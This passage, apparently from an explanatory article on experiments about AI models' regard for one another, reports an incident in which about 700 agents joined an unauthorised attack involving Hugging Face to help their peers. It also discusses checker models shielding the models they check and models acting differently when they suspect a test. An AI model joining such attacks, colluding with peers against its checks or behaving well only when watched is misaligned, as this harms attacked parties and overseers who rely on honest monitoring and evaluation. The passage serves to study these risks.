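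It would not necessarily be good if models genuinely cared about one another. Cassel and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR found that agents had joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some had risked their own task scores for the others. It is unclear whether they cared about one another's welfare. But developers often use one model to check another's work, and a checker that tends to protect the model it is checking is less useful.

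### Models that suspect a test

Another problem with all these studies is that a model may recognise that it is in an experiment. The dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma are famous, so training data probably includes descriptions of them and discussions of what a good or rational player does. Li and Shirado avoided telling their models that the public goods game was repeated, partly because the training data might have included the idea that cooperation is the better strategy in repeated games. A model that recognises the experiment may give the answer it associates with a decent participant, much as some people give because somebody is watching.

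In fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the study of welfare regard, models said they might be in a test. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers saw summaries rather than the full reasoning for every model except Kimi, and they expect that unspoken suspicion may have influenced the results.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the results in either direction. The model might be kinder than it would be at work, to look good, or it might be less inclined to help the struggling peer because it thinks the peer isn't real, even if it would help a real one. Models sometimes mistake real work for a test, as Cassel and colleagues note, so how they behave when they suspect a test may also tell us something about how they behave in use.
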